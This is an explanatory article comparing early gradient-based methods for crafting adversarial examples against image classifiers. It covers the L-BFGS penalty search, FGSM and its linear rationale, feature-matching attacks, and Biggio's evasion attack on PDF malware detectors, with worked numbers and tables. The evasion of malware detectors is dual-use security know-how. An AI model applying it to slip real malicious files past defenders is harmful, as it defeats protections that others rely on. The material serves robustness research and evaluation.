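# Early and linearity-based methods for crafting adversarial examples, compared by cost, iteration and assumptions

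## What an attack on a classifier computes

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. A person typically can't see the change. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers had already fooled linear spam filters this way in 2004, and Biggio and colleagues independently developed a gradient-based method in 2013.

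An attack is the procedure that finds the alteration, and attacks differ enormously in how much computation they need. The 2013 attack on deep networks ran a general-purpose optimiser many times for each image. A year later, another attack needed only a single gradient, and its designers took its success as evidence for their explanation of why networks are vulnerable. Whether the success of such a simple attack can support that explanation depends on what the attack computes.

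### From pixels to a cost

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function that takes such a list, written x, and returns a label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, split this function into two steps. The layers of the network first turn x into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The label is the class with the highest probability.

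Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "cat".

A single number for how badly a network's output fits a given label helps in both training the network and attacking it. This number is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives that label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 for "cat" and 1.41 for "dog". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) write the loss as J(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights, x is the image and y is the label. Training lowers J by changing θ with the images fixed, whereas an attack keeps θ fixed and changes the image from x to x + r, where r is the perturbation.

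Attacks work on the cost because it changes smoothly with the image. The predicted label stays constant over whole regions of images and then jumps, so it gives an attack no direction to follow. But the cost does not determine whether the label is correct. If the classifier gives the true class, "cat", a probability of 0.45, the cost is 0.80 whether the other two classes get 0.40 and 0.15 or 0.50 and 0.05. The classifier is right in the first case and wrong in the second.

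### The input gradient

The input gradient lists, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter, with the weights and all other pixels held fixed. The obvious way to compute it is to nudge the pixels one at a time and recompute the loss, which takes 785 evaluations for an MNIST digit and 150,529 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The result is also inexact because, as *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the optimisation theorist Nesterov's work, points out, a very small nudge magnifies rounding error and a large one gives an inaccurate slope.

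Backpropagation avoids both problems. A forward pass computes the loss and stores every intermediate value. A backward pass then applies the chain rule one operation at a time, from the loss back to the inputs. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through the example ln(a) + ab − sin(b) at a = 2 and b = 5. The forward pass gives 11.652. In the backward pass, the logarithm contributes 1/2 to the derivative with respect to a and the product contributes 5, for a total of 5.5. For b, the product contributes 2 and the sine about −0.28, for a total of 1.72. One backward pass gives both derivatives, and one would also be enough for a function with 150,528 inputs.

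According to the same survey, computing a full gradient takes less than six times as many operations as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as many, regardless of the number of inputs. In its benchmark with 50 variables, computing the gradient took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the function, while the nudging method took 28.63 times as long. The drawback is memory use, because the backward pass needs the stored intermediate values.

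An attacker computes gradients by backpropagation, as in training, but with respect to the input instead of the weights. Each gradient evaluation takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and is the natural unit for measuring an attack's computation. Some papers count the two passes separately, including *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of about a hundred attack implementations. It counts each pass as a query, so one gradient evaluation is two queries. *AttackBench* also warns against comparing attacks by number of iterations, because a single iteration can include restarts or an inner search that runs the model several times.

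### How large is a perturbation?

An image of three pixels might be changed by the perturbation r = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2). Its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04, which is 0.3. Its L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, 0.2. The perturbation (0.3, 0, 0) has the same L2 norm but a larger L-infinity norm, 0.3, because it puts the whole change into one pixel.

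The two measures differ much more when an image has more pixels. A change of 0.1 to every pixel of an MNIST digit has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, about the same L2 norm as turning only eight pixels from black to white. The choice of norm therefore determines which changes count as small. Carlini and Wagner hold that no such norm measures human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best. Researchers pick a norm and often a budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest perturbation they allow. A common L-infinity budget for small colour images is 8/255, or eight brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

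### Two problems that look like one

A minimum-norm attack tries to find the smallest perturbation that makes the model err. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way, as did Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) in *DeepFool*. A fixed-budget attack tries to maximise the model's loss with a perturbation no larger than ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the standard formulation of this version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, where the loss is maximised over a set of allowed perturbations.

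| | Minimum-norm attack | Fixed-budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| Optimises | the size of r, as small as possible | J(θ, x + r, y), as large as possible |
| Subject to | the model misclassifies x + r | the size of r is at most ε |
| Yields for one image | a distance | success or failure at ε |
| Usual summary | median or mean distance | share of images misclassified at ε |

In both problems x + r must still be an image, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

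Accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget and the median size of the smallest successful perturbation can rank two models differently. Suppose that, on five test images, the smallest successful perturbations have sizes 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.09 for model A, and 0.04 on every image for model B. Under an ideal attack with a budget of 0.03, A classifies two images correctly and B classifies all five correctly. With a budget of 0.05, A is still right on two, but B is right on none. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the budget. The median is twice as large for B, so comparing medians gives the same ranking as the 0.03 budget and the opposite ranking to the 0.05 budget.

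Real models also change rank when the budget changes. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested budgets other than the one prescribed for a widely used public ranking of defended models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 17 defences moved at least five places under the L2 norm. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, all ten models moved at least two places under L-infinity.

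Minimum-norm results are easier to convert into fixed-budget results than the reverse. Given a list of minimum distances, one can count how many exceed any budget. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) recommends minimum-norm attacks for evaluation for this reason. A fixed-budget attack gives a result for only one ε, and its perturbation tends to use the whole budget, so the size of that perturbation is a poor guide to the smallest one that would have worked. To compare their minimum-norm attack with the one-gradient attack of 2014, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore had to devise a rule. They used the smallest ε at which 90% of the images were misclassified, and noted that on some datasets even a very large ε never reached 100%. They also measured the results in L2, although the 2014 attack was built for L-infinity.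 The comparison is informative, but part of the gap it shows comes from the rule and the norm.

Neither kind of attack certifies robustness. Computing the exact minimum distance is impractical for a deep network, so the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on it, as Scionis and colleagues stress. When a fixed-budget attack fails, a successful perturbation may still exist within the budget.

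### Which error, and with what access

An untargeted attack tries to make the model give any wrong label, by raising the cost function J for the true label. A targeted attack tries to make it give one wrong label chosen in advance, such as "ostrich", by lowering J for that label. Any image that succeeds as a targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted perturbation is never larger than the smallest targeted one. With ten classes, one could run a targeted attack for each of the nine wrong labels and keep the result closest to the original image. Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks as a faster but often less accurate substitute for this. Distances from targeted and untargeted attacks should therefore not be listed in the same column without a warning.

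The gradient attacks of 2013 to 2017 assume full access to the model, which the security literature calls the white-box setting. NIST's definition of this setting includes knowledge of the training data, but a backward pass needs only the architecture and the weights. Few real attackers have even these, though the setting is useful for testing a model against the worst case. An attacker without access can still craft an adversarial example on their own model, and it may also work on the target model, an effect known as transfer.

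### Replacing a curve with its tangent

Linearising a function near a point means approximating it by the linear function with the same value and gradient there. With one variable, this replaces a curve by its tangent. For example, suppose the cost after a step of length h is 2h − h². At the starting point the cost is 0 and the slope is 2, so the linear approximation to the cost is 2h.

| Step h | Tangent predicts | Curve gives | Error |
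|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

Doubling the step quadruples the error. This holds approximately for smooth functions in general when steps are short, and the error is larger when the curve bends more sharply. In the last row, which matters most for attacks, the tangent predicts the largest gain, but the actual gain is zero.

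For an image, the tangent becomes a flat surface in as many dimensions as there are pixels. The prediction is J(θ, x + r, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·r, where g is the input gradient and g·r is the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. Because a linear function has the same slope everywhere, a formula can give the best perturbation without a search. An attack can use one tangent for the whole distance, or take a short step, compute a new tangent and continue from there. Each new tangent requires another gradient evaluation.

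### What it means for an attack to assume something

Papers on adversarial examples often describe an attack as assuming that networks are linear, or as assuming nothing. These descriptions conflate working assumptions with causal explanations. A working assumption is a condition that the computation needs in order to run or to succeed, such as that the cost function has a gradient, or that a full step in the direction the tangent gives as uphill still raises the cost. A causal explanation is a claim by the attack's designers about why adversarial examples exist.

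The 2013 attack does not use its designers' explanation for adversarial examples, and would run unchanged if that explanation were false. The procedure needs a loss that varies continuously with the image. The designers guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but lie close to practically every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. They admitted that they did not understand the matter deeply.

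The one-gradient attack is more closely connected to the explanation offered for it, because Goodfellow and colleagues derived the attack from the idea that networks behave too linearly. The attack can still succeed where that explanation fails. In the table above, a step of 0.5 raises the cost from 0 to 0.75 along a curved cost function. If a cost of 0.7 is enough to change the label, the attack works even though the cost is 0.25 below the linear prediction.

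A working assumption can also fail even though the model is vulnerable. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes models whose gradients are so uninformative that gradient-based attacks miss adversarial examples within the allowed range. Pintor and colleagues warn that such failures lead to premature conclusions about robustness.

The cause of adversarial examples is still an open question. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, find no consensus on the mechanism and propose that networks pack more features into their layers than there is room to keep separate. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also reports no consensus. Researchers developed attacks without knowing the cause. The L-BFGS attack appeared in December 2013, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in December 2014, DeepFool in November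 2015, an iterated form of FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack in 2016, and the now-standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD) in June 2017.

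## The first attack on deep networks, a penalised search with L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues took a classifier f, an image x and a wrong label t that they had picked in advance, and looked for the image closest to x that f would label t. In symbols, they wanted the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm that meets two conditions:

- f(x + r) = t, so the classifier gives the chosen label.
- Every pixel of x + r lies between 0 and 1.

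The condition on the pixels, called a "box constraint", is easy to handle because it only sets a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. The condition on the label is harder because the label gives an optimiser no slope to follow. The region of images that a deep network labels t can also have an irregular shape, with many points on its edge that are closer to the original image than their neighbours but not the closest overall.

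For a linear classifier and a single target label, the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This makes the nearest point easy to find. An attack that accepts any wrong label loses this advantage because its target combines several regions. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, therefore describe the untargeted problem as non-convex even when the model is linear.

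### Replacing the label condition with a cost

Szegedy and colleagues dropped the condition on the label and added a cost for missing it. For some positive constant c, they minimised

c · ‖r‖ + J(θ, x + r, t)

with the pixels still confined to the range from 0 to 1. The cost J is low when the network gives the target label a high probability. The first term therefore pulls the image back towards the original, the second pulls it towards the label t, and c sets the balance. Optimisers call this a penalty method.

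The attack's inner loop holds c fixed and uses the L-BFGS optimiser to find the best r. The outer loop checks whether the network now gives the label t, changes c and runs the optimiser again.

To see what c does, suppose an image has one pixel, with brightness 0.5, and there are two classes. The logit of the target class minus the logit of the original class is 10r − 2, so the label flips at r = 0.2. The table gives the r that minimises c · r² plus the cross-entropy loss for the target. The penalty uses the squared norm, as in Carlini and Wagner's restatement of the attack, because the square is smooth at r = 0.

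| c | Best r | Does the label flip? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | yes |
| 5 | 0.29 | yes |
| 12.5 | 0.20 | exactly on the boundary |
| 25 | 0.13 | no |

A larger c gives a smaller perturbation, until the perturbation is too small to work. The search should therefore find the largest c that still succeeds, which here is just under 12.5. Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the minimum c that succeeds, but with their formula every c below 12.5 succeeds, and lowering it only makes the perturbation bigger. They may have had in mind the equivalent formula in which the constant multiplies the loss instead of the perturbation, where "minimum" would be correct. The small distortions they report suggest that their code searched in the right direction.

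Later descriptions avoid the problem in different ways. Carlini and Wagner leave c on the perturbation term but describe searching for the c that gives the adversarial example of minimum distance. In their own attack, they put c on the loss term instead and search for the smallest value that works.

Tabacof and Valle also multiply the classification loss by the constant. They start from a tiny value and double it until a run succeeds. They then bisect between zero and that value, lowering the upper end of the interval after a success and raising the lower end after a failure. Zero itself always fails, because the best perturbation is then no perturbation at all. Each run starts from the perturbation the previous run found, which saves time. The attack still takes a lot of computation because it repeats the search so often. If the first success comes after ten doublings, the bisection takes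 eleven more runs, and each of the 21 runs may take up to 150 iterations.

### How L-BFGS uses past gradients

A gradient gives an optimiser a direction but not a distance. Comparing the gradients at two points gives an estimate of the distance. Suppose the slope of a cost function is −4 at position 0 and −3 at position 0.5. The slope has risen by 1 over a distance of 0.5, so the curvature is about 2. At that rate the slope will reach zero after a further 1.5, at position 2, which is exactly the minimum if the cost function is a parabola.

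With many pixels, the curvature is a matrix, called the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of pixels. The Hessian for an MNIST digit has 614,656 entries. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, it would take up 144 gigabytes (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2022, *LP-BFGS Attack*). Quasi-Newton methods estimate the Hessian instead of computing it. The best known is BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. After each step, BFGS compares the change in position, s, with the change in the gradient, y, and corrects its estimate B of the Hessian so that Bs = y. This is the calculation from the previous paragraph in many dimensions.

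L-BFGS is the limited-memory version. It stores no matrix, only the most recent pairs of s and y. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 pairs, which comes to 23,520 numbers for an MNIST digit. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Compute the cost and its gradient at the current image.
2. Combine the gradient with the stored pairs to get a direction.
3. Try a full step in that direction, and adjust its length until the cost has fallen enough and the slope along the direction has flattened enough.
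4. Store the new pair of changes and discard the oldest.

The variant for box constraints, L-BFGS-B, also works out at each step which pixels should stay at their limits, and optimises over the others.

This procedure is not specific to images or neural networks, because it needs only the value and gradient of a function. An attacker with full access to the model can get the gradient by backpropagation if the loss is differentiable. The loss does not have to be nearly linear, since the optimiser estimates its curvature and takes it into account.

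L-BFGS also makes an assumption about curvature. *Comparing BFGS and OGR for Second-Order Optimization* (2025) points out that BFGS forces its curvature estimate to be positive in every direction, which suits convex functions. The estimate is wrong where a network's loss curves downwards. The step can still lower the loss, because the optimiser checks the loss before accepting the step, but the advantage over plain gradient descent may shrink.

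### Why the answer is only approximate

Szegedy and colleagues state that the penalty method would find the exact nearest image if the loss were convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. For a convex loss, a plot of the lowest loss reachable at each perturbation size falls steeply at first and then levels off. The weighted sum is smallest where this curve falls at rate c. Lowering c moves that point steadily toward larger perturbations, until it reaches the smallest size at which the label flips. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so the optimiser finds the true minimum for each c.

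This argument assumes that the cost alone determines the label, which is true only with two classes. With more, the optimiser may use part of the perturbation to lower the scores of classes that had no chance of being predicted, and it can end up farther from x than necessary even when the classifier is linear.

Deep networks cause a more serious problem, because the attack can miss the smallest perturbation that succeeds. The curve of lowest loss against perturbation size can be non-convex, and minimising the weighted sum then skips part of it. As c falls, the best perturbation jumps from a small one that fails to a large one that succeeds, although one in between might have been enough. The optimiser can also stop at a local minimum that is not the global one, and bisection relies on there being a single value of c at which failure turns into success. One later remedy, in *Augmented Lagrangian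 Adversarial Attacks* (2020), is to adapt the penalty weight during the attack.

### How small the perturbations were

The approximation was good enough for Szegedy and colleagues to find a close adversarial example for every sample they tried. They tested several MNIST classifiers, AlexNet and QuocNet, which has about a billion weights and was trained on images from YouTube. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, which is the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixels. On AlexNet, distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an image file.

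For MNIST, they reported the average distortion needed to reduce a classifier's accuracy on its training images to zero. "Weight decay" in the table refers to a penalty on large weights during training.

| MNIST classifier | Error on unaltered test images | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
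| Sigmoid network, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Sigmoid network, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Classifier on autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 |

A distortion of 0.058 on an MNIST digit is an L2 norm of about 1.6. The deep networks were far more accurate than the linear classifiers, but fooling them took about as much distortion as fooling the linear classifier with the least weight decay. Heavy weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed to fool a linear classifier, but that classifier misclassified a fifth of unaltered digits.

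Random noise had almost no effect by comparison. Both sigmoid networks still made no errors under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, which was larger than the distortions that had reduced their accuracy to zero. Noise of standard deviation 1 made digits barely readable to a person, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters much more than its size, and directions that fool the network are rare enough that random sampling seldom finds one.

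### Whether the examples fool other models

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples made for one network tend to be hard for other models to classify too. They tested the examples made for each MNIST classifier on the others, to check whether an optimiser with full access to a network was only exploiting quirks of that network's weights.

The transfer results are uneven and have to be compared with each model's normal error rate. Examples made for the smaller sigmoid network caused 28.9% errors in the linear classifier with the least weight decay, whose normal error on the training images was 6.7%. The same examples caused 21.1% errors in the linear classifier with the most weight decay, but its normal error was 21.2%, so they had no visible effect. Examples made for this heavily regularised classifier transferred best, causing errors of 48.1% and 47% in the two sigmoid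 networks. They also had the largest distortion, 0.14.

In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the training data mattered. They split the MNIST training set into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. All three misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images.

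| Test images altered by | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on A, distortion 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Attack on B, distortion 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Attack on C, distortion 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Attack on A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Attack on B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
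| Attack on C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations barely transferred between networks with different training data. This would be expected of a minimum-norm attack, which stops as soon as the image crosses the attacked network's boundary. If another network's boundary lies slightly farther out, that network still classifies the image correctly. Scaling the perturbations up to 0.1 in the same direction raised the error rates to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size caused error rates under 3%. The networks are evidently vulnerable in some of the same directions, even when they have no training images in common.

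### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the space of images that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. The noise experiments fit the claim that adversarial examples are rare.

The comparison of adversarial examples with the rational numbers is harder to defend, because the rationals have zero total length on the number line. A network's logits change continuously with the image, so if a wrong class has the largest logit by any margin, it also has the largest logit for every image close enough. Each such adversarial example therefore lies in a region with nonzero volume.

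Tabacof and Valle measured how stable these adversarial regions are. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two for MNIST and one for ImageNet, and added random noise to each image 100 times. They needed noise considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to move the images completely out of the adversarial regions. The regions around the original images were even more stable. The adversarial regions are therefore not isolated points, though they could still lie near almost every image, as Szegedy and colleagues claimed.

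The paper's own results also count against the idea that adversarial examples require an intricate landscape. Linear classifiers have flat boundaries and no real pockets, yet the least regularised one was about as easy to fool as the sigmoid networks.

To look for a source of instability in the weights, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can magnify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth. Their product is about 790,000, so in principle a tiny change in the image could become an enormous one at the output. Szegedy and colleagues warn that large limits do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would rule them out.

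The attack itself uses neither the pockets nor these limits.

### A gradient attack on malware detectors

Biggio, Corona and colleagues, who worked on computer security, had developed a similar attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that they posted online in 2017. They considered a detector that gives each file or message a score, with positive scores meaning "malicious". The attacker lowers the score as far as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original. This fixed-budget attack has no penalty weight to search for. They named BFGS and L-BFGS as possible optimisers but chose gradient descent, projecting back to the permitted distance whenever a step went too far.

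They went past the boundary because a defender can defeat an attack that only just succeeds by moving the detection threshold slightly. An attacker therefore does better to aim for a confident mistake.

Their most distinctive addition is a density term that rewards samples close to known legitimate ones. Far from any training data, a classifier's score is more or less arbitrary, and gradient descent may stop there without having fooled the detector. On MNIST, the attack without this term turned a 3 into an image that a linear classifier labelled a 7 but that hardly resembled one. With the term, the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

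The main experiment used malicious PDF files, which the detectors recognised by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't safely remove them, so Biggio and colleagues allowed only additions. With five to ten additions, they got past a linear detector almost every time. Because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, the attack kept adding the same keyword until its count reached the permitted maximum, then moved on to the next.

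Neural networks seemed much more robust, largely because the attack's gradient descent often stalled. The network's final sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 when its output is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when its output is 0.999, so for many malicious files the gradient was too close to zero for the descent to make progress. The density term gave it a direction to follow, and the attack then worked far more often. The L-BFGS attack can also fail when the gradient is close to zero.

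### Matching a network's internal representation

Two years after the original attack, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, used the same optimiser with a different objective that contains no label. They took a source image, such as a car, and a guide image from another class, such as a dog, and altered the source so that its activations in one chosen layer came as close as possible to the guide's.

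They let each pixel change by at most 10 of 255 brightness steps. This L-infinity limit is a box around the source image, so L-BFGS-B can enforce it directly, without the constant c or the outer search.

In a test on 100 random pairs of photographs, a network similar to AlexNet never gave the altered image its original label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's label. The altered images' activations also had much the same neighbours as those of real images of the guide's class, which was not true of images made with the 2013 attack.

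To test whether a linear approximation would have been enough, Sabour and colleagues then ran the same optimisation on the network's linearisation at the source image. The resulting images closed at most a fifth of the distance to the guide's activations, whereas the full optimisation closed half or more in all but the earliest layers. They concluded that excessive linearity may not explain this type of adversarial example. The result shows that a general-purpose optimiser can reach images that a single linearisation misses. It does not settle whether linearity explains ordinary adversarial examples, because imitating thousands of activations is much harder than changing one label.

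### Later attacks that estimate curvature

Most later attacks use simpler gradient steps instead of quasi-Newton methods. One exception is a variant in *Foolbox* (2017), a toolbox of attacks, which uses the SLSQP optimiser. SLSQP accepts a condition on the loss as a constraint, so the attack can minimise the perturbation directly without searching over the penalty weight.

LP-BFGS, a 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the weighted sum of perturbation size and loss and still estimates curvature from successive gradients. It alters only a small number of colour values, chosen in advance for their influence on the network's decision. With 1,000 values, the estimated curvature matrix has a million entries and fits easily in memory, so the attack can use full BFGS instead of the limited-memory version. It also fixes c, the weight on the loss term, at 1,000 instead of searching for it.

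On ImageNet photographs, LP-BFGS with the cross-entropy loss fooled a standard network 97.6% of the time by altering 1,000 values. The Carlini–Wagner attack, restricted to the same values, succeeded 96.2% of the time with much smaller perturbations, whose average L2 norm was 1.86, against 12.75 for LP-BFGS. When Zhang and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner cost function in LP-BFGS, the average norm fell to 2.69 and the success rate to 83.9%. In this comparison, the curvature estimate in LP-BFGS gave no clear advantage over Adam, the gradient optimiser in the Carlini–Wagner attack.

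Researchers have since turned to estimates of curvature that take less computation. *SORA* (2026) approximates the loss near an image with a quadratic function, with almost no extra computation, and uses this approximation to choose the step size for attacks during training.

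## The linear explanation and the one-step sign attack

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to neural networks responding too linearly to their inputs, and they derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from this explanation. The derivation starts with a linear classifier.

### Many small changes add up

An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, so it discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should therefore assign the same class to an image after a perturbation that changes every pixel by less than that. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear classifier may assign a different class if the image has enough pixels.

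A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each pixel by a weight, then adds the results and a constant b to get a single logit, w·x + b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a logit s, turns the logit into the probability of the first class. A perturbation r changes the logit by w·r, the sum of each pixel's change times its weight.

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the logit rises most when every pixel moves by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The rise is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n pixels with an average absolute weight of m. Adding more pixels leaves the L-infinity norm of the perturbation at ε, but the effect on the logit keeps growing.

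For example, an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and ε is 0.25. Each pixel can shift the logit by 0.005, and together they can shift it by 3.92. If the logit starts at 2, the first class has a probability of 0.88. Moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the logit to −1.92 and the probability to 0.13.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the contributions of 0.005 mostly cancel. The resulting shift in the logit has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005 times the square root of 784, or 0.14. Lowering the logit from 2 to 0 would take a shift of more than fourteen standard deviations. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast in their experiments, where networks withstood noise larger than the perturbations that fooled them.

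The worst-case shift grows in proportion to n and the effect of noise grows with the square root of n, so their ratio is the square root of n. This ratio is 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The calculation assumes that the average weight stays fixed as n grows. If weights instead shrink as one over the square root of n, the effect of noise stays constant and the worst-case shift grows with the square root of n.

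Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

### Why deep networks might behave the same way

The argument so far concerns linear models. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the common kinds are close to linear because their designers wanted them to be easy to train.

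A ReLU, the most common unit in image classifiers, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Both functions are made of linear pieces. An LSTM, a network for sequences such as text, carries information from one step to the next largely by addition.

Even sigmoid units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve, are nearly linear in the middle of that curve. The tangent at zero gives 0.75 for an input of 1, where the true output is 0.73, but 1.5 for an input of 4, where the true output is 0.98. In the flat parts of the curve the gradient is close to zero and training stalls, so practitioners tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the middle.

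Goodfellow and colleagues present the extension of these observations to whole networks as a hypothesis. A network of ReLU units is exactly linear only while the same units stay active, and a perturbation of size ε may turn many of them on or off. They reasoned that if this matters little, a perturbation computed as though the network were linear should still cause errors. This gave them both an attack and a test of their explanation, though it left open how much the test could prove.

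### From the tangent to the sign of the gradient

FGSM limits the perturbation r to a fixed budget in the L-infinity norm. For a deep network, no known formula gives the r within this budget that maximises the loss J(θ, x + r, y). FGSM therefore replaces the loss with its linearisation at the image x, J(θ, x, y) + g·r, where g is the input gradient.

The first term does not depend on r, so only g·r matters. This is a sum with one term per pixel, and the budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The largest possible value of the term for pixel i is ε|gᵢ|, which the attacker gets by moving the pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ. The whole perturbation is

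r = ε · sign(g)

and the linearised cost rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This is the earlier argument about weights, with the input gradient in place of w. Where a gradient entry is exactly zero, the linearised cost gives no reason to move the pixel either way. The usual convention, which Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) state in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, is that the sign of zero is zero, so the pixel stays as it was.

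Goodfellow and colleagues confusingly write that they linearise the cost "around the current value of θ", the network's weights. Their formula takes the gradient with respect to the image x, so the linearisation is in the image, with the weights held at their current values. Linearising in the weights would show how the cost changes during training, which doesn't help someone alter an image. Akhtar and Mian (2018) repeat the phrase in their survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, although their formula also differentiates with respect to the image. Lyu and colleagues state explicitly that they expand the loss at the point x.

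FGSM as first published is untargeted. The targeted version computes the gradient for a chosen label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Carlini and Wagner describe FGSM in this form. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used it with the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. On ImageNet, where many classes are breeds of dog, this avoids uninteresting successes such as misclassifying one breed as another.

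### The same argument with other norms

The sign in FGSM comes entirely from the L-infinity constraint. Under another norm, a different perturbation maximises the same linearised loss.

Under an L2 budget, r may be any vector of length at most ε. The product g·r is largest when r points in the same direction as g, so the best perturbation is the gradient rescaled to length ε. Under an L1 budget, the absolute changes to all pixels may add up to at most ε. Changing the pixel with the largest absolute gradient entry increases g·r most per unit of change, so the whole budget goes into that pixel.

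The table shows the three solutions for an image of three pixels with gradient (6, −3, 2) and ε = 0.1.

| Budget | Best perturbation | Predicted rise in cost |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 1.1 |
| L2 | (0.086, −0.043, 0.029) | 0.7 |
| L1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.6 |

The rise is always ε times the dual norm of the gradient, meaning the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. An L-infinity budget pairs with the gradient's L1 norm (11 here), an L1 budget with its L-infinity norm (6), and an L2 budget with its L2 norm (7). The L-infinity attack gains the most partly because the same ε allows a larger perturbation, with an L2 norm of 0.17, well outside the L2 budget of 0.1.

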